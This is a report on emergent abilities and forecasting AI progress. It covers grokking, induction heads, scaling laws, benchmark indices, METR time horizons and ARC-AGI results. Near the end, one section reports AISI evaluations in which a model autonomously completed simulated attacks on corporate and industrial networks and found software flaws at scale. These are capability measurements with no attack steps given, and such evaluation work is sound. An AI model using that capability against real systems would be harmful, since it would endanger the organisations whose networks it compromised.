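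It also gives forecasters something to measure before that point. If per-step accuracy has gone from 80% to 90%, they can work out what another halving of the error would do. However, the calculation assumes errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit they aren't. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right because it fails completely on one task in ten and makes no mistakes on the rest. It then solves 90% of tasks, but the formula predicts 12%.

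Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that loss was already improving in models whose scores were still flat, but they noted that this didn't show at what model size the score would rise. They also pointed out that many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a model chooses one answer, so errors can't build up over a chain of steps.

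Other researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and C-Eval. It scored them by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three scores stayed flat until the model's loss on general text fell below a certain level, and then improved. The paper proposes defining an emergent ability by that loss instead of by model size, so that a small model trained for a long time can reach the same point as a large one.

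A flat average score can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tasks where, as models grow, scores on some questions fall and then rise, while scores on questions of a different difficulty rise and then fall. The overall score looks flat, but sorting the questions by difficulty shows that the models are changing.

### A network that learns to add

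In one small case, researchers have looked behind a network's scores and worked out what it does.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which is 126 in ordinary arithmetic and 126 − 113 = 13 on this clock. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

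The network soon got every training sum right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised its examples. It stayed like this until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, when its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. This late, sudden change from memorising to solving is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds the angles, so numbers that go past 113 wrap round automatically. For a given frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

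cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The sine has a matching identity. The model then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, and this value is largest, at 1, when c is correct.

One frequency would not separate the right answer from its neighbours, since with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer next to it about −2. The network did much worse when Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five from its output, but its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

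Once the researchers knew the network's method, they could look for signs of it earlier in training. To measure "restricted loss", they kept only the five frequencies in the output and tested the network, which shows how well the new method works by itself. To measure "excluded loss", they deleted those frequencies and tested the network on its training sums, which shows how much it still relies on memory.

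| Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method forms and takes over from memory | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It discards the memorised answers | Jumps to nearly 100% |

Weight decay causes the last phase. This training rule keeps shrinking the network's parameters, much like the third term in AlphaGo Zero's training formula. It favours the rotation method, which works with smaller parameters than a memorised list of answers. Accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised answers, well after the rotation method has formed.

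So the network did change its method, from remembering to calculating, but the change took about 8,000 epochs. The metric objection doesn't explain away the jump, because loss on the new sums is continuous and also dropped suddenly. The score stayed flat while the network was steadily learning, unlike AlphaGo Zero's rating, which rose smoothly and didn't show how late it learned ladders. The network also meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence.

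Nanda and colleagues could not have used any of this to predict the jump, because they found the five frequencies in the finished network and only then looked for them in earlier snapshots. They say they have no general way to tell in advance when such a change will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, reports that researchers still typically derive such measures from the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages.

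They have had more success in explaining the causes. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training examples, accuracy on old and new sums rises together, and that without weight decay or a similar rule, the network never groks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later theory in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In one, called "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when researchers retrain it on too few examples.

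### Circuits that copy earlier text

Grokking is a laboratory curiosity on a toy task. A similar change happens early in the training of ordinary language models.

Transformers contain attention heads, components that choose which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied one kind, the induction head, which completes repeated patterns (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B coming next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks every token with the token before it, so the induction head can find B by looking for a token marked with A.

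Induction heads let a model use information from the text in front of it, such as a name it never saw in training. To measure this, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15, so the extra context multiplied the probability of the right token by less than 1.2. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, a factor of 1.5, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models is the first one or two per cent of training. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

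The models' mistakes changed too. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the repeated phrase "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. An improvement in their old ability alone would not explain the new error, which suggests that they were using a new method.

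Further experiments support this. An ordinary induction head requires two heads in different layers, so single-layer models cannot form one, and they never made the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models did make the jump. In small models built only from attention heads, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the gain from context. The evidence for large models is weaker, because it rests mostly on induction heads forming at the same time as the jump, and the researchers had only 15 snapshots of each training run.

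Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, identified three smaller circuits whose interaction makes the heads form suddenly. This resembles the 20-step task, except that the missing parts are inside the network. A circuit that lacks one part may be of little use, so the first parts to form can leave the score almost unchanged.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of the text. Doubling the length makes the head take about four times as long to form. Nobody has shown that the same rule holds for a full-sized model.

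Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar jumps in Pythia, a public family of language models with saved snapshots from training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated list of numbers. It gave the right number almost no probability for most of the 143,000-step run, then the probability rose sharply between two neighbouring snapshots 1,000 steps apart. At the same time, several attention heads began attending to the right earlier tokens. When the researchers copied those heads' attention patterns into the earlier snapshot, it gained most of the ability, so those patterns were most of what it had lacked.

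*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures of a model's writing, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. This makes it less likely that the sudden change is an artefact of scoring, but unlike the work on attention heads, the paper does not identify which part of the network changed.

### The same model trained twice

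Pythia models with identical designs learned to continue the list of numbers at different points in training. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten "seeds", which determine the random numbers training starts from, at each of five model sizes. Some of the smallest models never learned the task. All models with 160 million parameters or more did, and larger models usually learned it earlier.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had already argued that such luck explains many of the jumps between model sizes. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between.

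As the models grew, the share of training runs that succeeded rose gradually. If that share rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next, the average score rises modestly, but the most common result changes from failure to success. Laboratories usually train one large model at each size, so they may see a sharp jump when the probability of success has risen only a little. With different random seeds, the same family of models could show a smooth curve.

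Zhao and colleagues found fault with both sides of the earlier debate. Their runs still split into successes and failures under a continuous measure of error, so the split was not an artefact of scoring. But the size at which one family of models jumps is partly due to chance, and may be larger than the smallest size that can learn the task. They did find a real minimum. Networks with one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and the group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, though most runs at that size still failed.

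For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a public language model, randomly reset its last layers 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. With 500 million parameters, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The copies near zero had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. With 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all the copies had learned it. Zhao and colleagues think that learning this format causes the jumps on MMLU. If so, a sudden rise in the score may be weak evidence of what the model knows about history or law.

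The clearest difference in kind came from a grammar task. The models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on the structure of the sentence, as in English, and one based only on the order of the words. The models were then tested on new sentences to show which rule they had learned. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% on this test, and some scored zero. These models had the same design, size and training data, so only the random seed determined which rule they used.

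The models were small, and the Qwen experiment reset part of a finished model because training 80 models from scratch would cost too much. Larger models also succeeded more reliably, so luck should matter most for tasks that a model of a given size can only just learn. Unfortunately, those are the tasks for which people most want forecasts. Zhao and colleagues recommend separately predicting the chance that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will do.

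### Predicting a score before the model exists

Developers can predict a model's loss very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to a series of small models, where C is training computation and L is loss. The constant c is the part of the loss that more computation can never remove, since text is never fully predictable. The exponent b is negative, so the rest shrinks as C grows. If b were −0.1, for instance, each tenfold increase in computation would remove about a fifth of it. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, and the final loss came out very close.

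Predicting an ability from a predicted loss is harder. If an ability appears once loss falls below a certain level, a forecaster also needs to know that level, as Fermi did for his reactor. Nobody has observed the level for an ability that no model has yet shown.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used small models to predict when larger ones will gain an ability. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. After fine-tuning, smaller models begin to beat chance at tasks where they had only been guessing. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve that predicts when larger models will manage the task without fine-tuning. They tested this method on four benchmarks where large models already beat chance. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models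 trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

A factor of four is useful but small. PaLM, the first of these models to pass Word in Context, used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, so a forecast from GPT-3 would not have extended that far. The method also requires choosing the task in advance and having examples of it, so a laboratory could use it to foresee only those dangers that someone has thought to test for.

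A later paper led by Schaeffer, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), traces a further problem with multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. Loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the right answer, while the score also depends on how the model divides the rest. Suppose a larger model raises the right option from 20% to 30%, but raises one wrong option from 15% to 35%. Its loss on the question improves, but it now gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option changes with model size.

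In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task scores from loss and found that a simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. A task that doesn't fit a straight line may still be predictable with another curve, but a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing the result.

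*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast the scores of other networks, instead of choosing curves by hand. The network uses the losses on individual tokens, because an average can hide a large improvement on the few tokens that matter for a task. Across 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44% better than the standard S-shaped curves. But it learns from past tasks, so it may still do badly on an ability unlike any of them.

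Researchers still disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents emergent abilities as one of the most interesting effects of scale but says that their abruptness is contested. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can reveal about large ones, concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in task scores but do not remove it. More encouragingly, it reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even when their size and design differ, as long as they trained on the same data. A laboratory that changes its data between generations of models therefore has to measure the relationship between loss and ability again.

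## Measurements of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Recent frontier models, the most capable of their time, have followed the trend on some measures and far exceeded it on others. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games where the best model had scored 0.5% six months earlier. On the broadest index of AI ability, Astra scored close to the trend of the previous two years.

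### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can cover several years of progress, because old models score near zero on the hard ones and new models score near 100% on the easy ones. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

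The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same S-curve as in the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of an opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.2, a model ten points better should score 88%, and a model ten points worse should score 12%.

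Epoch AI fits all the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. When it launched the index, it described a model as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each definition depends on the other, as in chess ratings, which can compare players who have never met. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations.

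As with Elo, only the gaps between values matter. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The table shows some of the models that have led the index.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
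| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI found that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so Astra continued the faster trend.

AI Impacts' method measures this acceleration in years. At 8 points a year, the index would have taken just over five years to climb from GPT-4 to Astra's level. It took three and a half, so Astra came less than two years early. Starting from GPT-4 somewhat understates Astra's lead, because GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals. Even so, the lead is much less than the ten years Christiano estimated for the final version of AlphaGo.

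The steps between successive leaders are small too. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but The Decoder reports that the lead then changed 17 times, with a typical leader holding it for about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points. Epoch's 90% range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a typical new leader beats the old one by less than the uncertainty in its own score.

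### Whether reasoning models changed the slope

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer.

Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and two separate straight lines gave the best predictions for those three. Epoch AI thinks reasoning models were probably the cause.

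The dates fit less well with the idea that reasoning models sped up progress. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model, and to October 2024 on the length of task that models can complete. These dates come from a handful of models and could easily be wrong by a few months. But if the April date is right, something else had already begun to speed up progress.

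Some of the gap between 14 and 6 points a year may also come from differences in investment. Once reasoning models proved successful, laboratories had little reason to put their best people and most of their computing power into the older kind. Reasoning models probably explain much of the faster slope, but nobody has separated their effect from that of spending.

Reasoning models changed both how developers train a model and what the model does before answering. This change resembles adding search to AlphaGo's policy network, since both let a system work on a problem instead of giving its first guess. But the network is still a transformer that produces one token at a time, and the new method caused only a small jump in scores. Three months after o1-mini, the full o1 scored six points higher, which put it about half a year ahead of the old trend.

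Whether the slope changed at all depends partly on the scale. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Liedes's objection to Elo is the same. The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure. If researchers mostly write new tests for the skills that developers are working on, such as mathematics and coding, the index will rise faster than general ability.

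### How long a task a model can complete

The research group METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours, then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

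METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting an S-curve to its results, with the probability of success falling as tasks get longer, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is the time a person takes, and the model may take much more or much less.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
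| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 3.6 hours at the 196-day rate and 17 hours at the 89-day rate.

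Steady progress on this measure means repeated doubling, so each period adds more hours than the last. A horizon that doubles every 89 days would have grown from 5.3 hours to over nine in ten weeks. The measured horizon rose to 12 hours in that time, but the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish nine hours from twelve, so the rise is not clear evidence of a jump.

The choice of a 50% success rate also matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record on the original tasks, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The model was therefore a clear advance for people who wanted it to attempt long tasks, but almost no advance for those who needed it to be reliable.

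METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A curve can show where a model starts to fail only if the model fails often enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. When a model solves most of those, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks. METR could therefore show that Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

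Errors in the human times add to the problem. If some tasks take people half as long as METR thinks and others twice as long, success appears to depend less on length than it actually does. The fitted curve then falls too slowly and crosses 50% too far out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it doesn't rule out no change or a cut as large as 60%.

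Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons double every seven months, screen use is three to four years behind software. METR also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. A jump in the main series is therefore a jump in software work and may not extend to other tasks.

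### How a percentage can jump under steady progress

ARC Prize is a foundation that makes tests which are easy for people and hard for machines. In its third, ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Members of the public can solve all of the games. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Astra's 62.7% in September used the same standard set-up. (Scores vary with the software around the model, and with OpenAI's own, Astra reached 99.9%.)

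A score that runs from 0 to 100% can do this even when ability grows at a constant rate. In Epoch's formula, the log-odds of a score p, defined as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), rises linearly with capability. Suppose it increases by 1.5 per period, the equivalent of about 260 Elo points.

| Period | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 2 | −3.1 | 4% |
| 3 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 4 | −0.1 | 48% |
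| 5 | 1.4 | 80% |

The score rises by three points between the first two periods and by over thirty between the last two. A straight line through the first two scores gives 13% for the fifth period, but the model scores 80%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in late July, between the March and September results. In log-odds, the best score rose from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. It gained 4.5 in four months and then 1.4 in six weeks, or about one a month in both periods. Astra's result was therefore in line with the rate up to July, although it exceeded all earlier scores by a wide margin in percentage points.

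Three results cannot establish a trend, and the first is unreliable because a score of half a per cent depends on very few levels. A rate of one a month is extremely fast. If the general index rose by seven or eight points over those six months, each extra point more than doubled the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks differ in how steep their curves are, and that on a steep one "a little extra intelligence goes a long way".

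ARC Prize nonetheless calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and its observations of how the model plays suggest why the curve is so steep. Before launching the test, its researchers expected a model that solved a game to need far more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. They found that the best models behave in an almost binary way, because once a model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. With OpenAI's software around it, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. A slight improvement in working out rules can therefore turn a near-zero score on a game into a near-perfect one.

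The evidence for a change of method is weaker. Astra kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording each object's position and planning moves in order. This is a difference in degree, since ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar and says that Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density.

People who use these models see much less difference between them. On the website Arena, visitors vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and the site converts the votes into Elo-style ratings. In the coding ratings for mid-October 2026, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Astra had 1,542 points and Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, had 1,550. That gap is well within the margin of error. Arena's overall leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was 21 points ahead of Opus 4.6, which means that voters should prefer its answers to Opus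 4.6's about 53% of the time. Both models may already answer most visitors' questions so well that a better model would be hard to notice.

### OpenAI's o3 and two sets of puzzles

ARC Prize had announced a step change once before, in December 2024. Each puzzle in its first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released, scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It called this a "step-function increase" and said that no GPT model had adapted to new tasks in this way before.

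François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, wrote that language models had taken four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. He concluded that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives two scores missing from that comparison, 32% for o1 and 53% for a system that the researcher Jeremy Berman built by combining an ordinary language model with a program that evolved candidate solutions.

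| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | −2.9 |
| o1 | 32% | −0.8 |
| Berman's system | 53% | 0.1 |
| o3, within the cost limit | 76% | 1.1 |
| o3, 172 times the computing | 88% | 1.9 |

The log-odds rose by 2.2 from GPT-4o to o1, and by 1.9 from o1 to o3 at the lower cost. So if there was a step change, it came in two parts of similar size, the larger with the first reasoning models and the other with o3. Chollet had good reason to say that something had changed since GPT-4o, but much of that change came before o3.

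ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, uses the same kind of grid, but its puzzles require the solver to combine several rules or apply them according to context. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on it, which gave sceptics fair reason to question the model's new ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI had also trained the December 2024 version of o3 on public examples from ARC-AGI-1, so part of its high score on that test may have come from practice.

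The 3.0% score is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC Prize had confirmed with OpenAI that the released o3 was a different model from the one it tested in December. The score also fits ARC Prize's expectations in the original announcement, which said that o3 still failed some easy tasks and would probably struggle with the next test, according to Best of AI's summary, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

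Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly with later models. xAI's Grok 4 scored 16% in July 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026. Over the ten months from o3's release, the log-odds rose by 4.7, or about 1.4 every three months, which is close to the steady rate in the made-up example. Some of the progress came from outside the models. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and tries again, the year's defining idea. Some entrants got competitive results this way with networks of only seven million parameters.

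Given the later scores, o3's 3.0% looks like the early part of an S-curve. Models of the same general type went on to solve most of the puzzles, so the low score does not show that reasoning models lacked the ability. But it is evidence against the idea that o3 had reached a level in 2024 at which new puzzles of this kind would be easy.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

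The advance looks smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results, reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting only finished attacks leaves out Opus 4.6's partial progress, as all-or-nothing scoring did with arithmetic. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten attempts, so being the first to finish can be partly luck.

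On shorter tasks, Mythos Preview solved over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, but several rivals did about as well, according to UC Today. Its advantage appeared mainly over long sequences of actions, where small differences in reliability add up.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, argued that people were overreacting. Citing a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam, he wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's index. He also objected to using METR's chart as evidence of general intelligence, because it covers only software tasks and does not separate improvements in models from improvements in the tools around them.

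AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. This is consistent with Marcus's point about the index, because a model can be on trend across dozens of benchmarks and ahead of the trend in one field.

The lead was also short. When AISI tested again, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos Preview. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. That version also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. "Cooling Tower" is a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before. AISI concluded that a notable jump can come without the release of a new model.

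The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that these simulations had no defenders and no security monitoring. They therefore show what the model could do to a weakly protected network. Even so, the effects outside the laboratory were sudden. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. Part of the increase must reflect how many people went looking for flaws once Anthropic had announced that the model could find them by itself. Still, the jump looks like a threshold, reached when a model could find flaws cheaply enough to be worth running on everything.

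### Models that outsiders had not seen

The most recent measurement supports a further change of slope at one company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, with many private benchmarks added. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that, on this index, the company's models had improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's central estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

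The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests, as one possible explanation for the lower figure, that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. If so, part of the apparent doubling reflects a correction of that error rather than faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

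METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training computation. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but said this figure was very uncertain. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that AI was speeding up research there but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

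The assessment also bears on whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. METR's data also included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With those models included, Mythos looks like the start of a period of faster progress.

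## How much further work adds to an existing system

A developer can improve an AI system in four ways. The developer can train it for longer or build a larger version, which lowers the loss along a curve like the one OpenAI fitted for GPT-4. A second way is to train it better, with cleaner data, a different network design or rewards for correct answers, so that the network learns more from the same computation. A third is to spend more inference compute, the computation a trained system uses for one answer or move, so that the system reasons for longer or makes many attempts and submits the best. The fourth is to improve the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, which leaves the network itself unchanged.

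Between October 2015 and March 2016, DeepMind mostly trained AlphaGo for longer and on better games. Today's developers do all four kinds of work at once, so comparing the four kinds requires a common unit.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training computation as that unit. Suppose a developer trains a model with computation C and then improves it in some other way. If an unimproved model would need computation C′ to score as well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, if a model with a calculator matches a model without one that was trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

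Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' results, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one most likely to be right. The pair beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had learned from the same problems but had no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 26-fold. Training the verifier took only 0.05% as much computation as the original training, but each answer took 200 times as much computation.

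Interpolation can sometimes give an estimate of how much extra training would match an improvement. A later verifier, which learned from people's judgements of every step in a solution, raised a maths score by 8 percentage points. In the same tests, 200 times as much training raised the score by 20 points. If every doubling of training adds the same number of points, the new verifier raised the score by as much as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training would have.

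| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible programs | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
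| Further training on cleaner scientific papers | about 5 on science; over 67 on maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Training on human examples and preferences | over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

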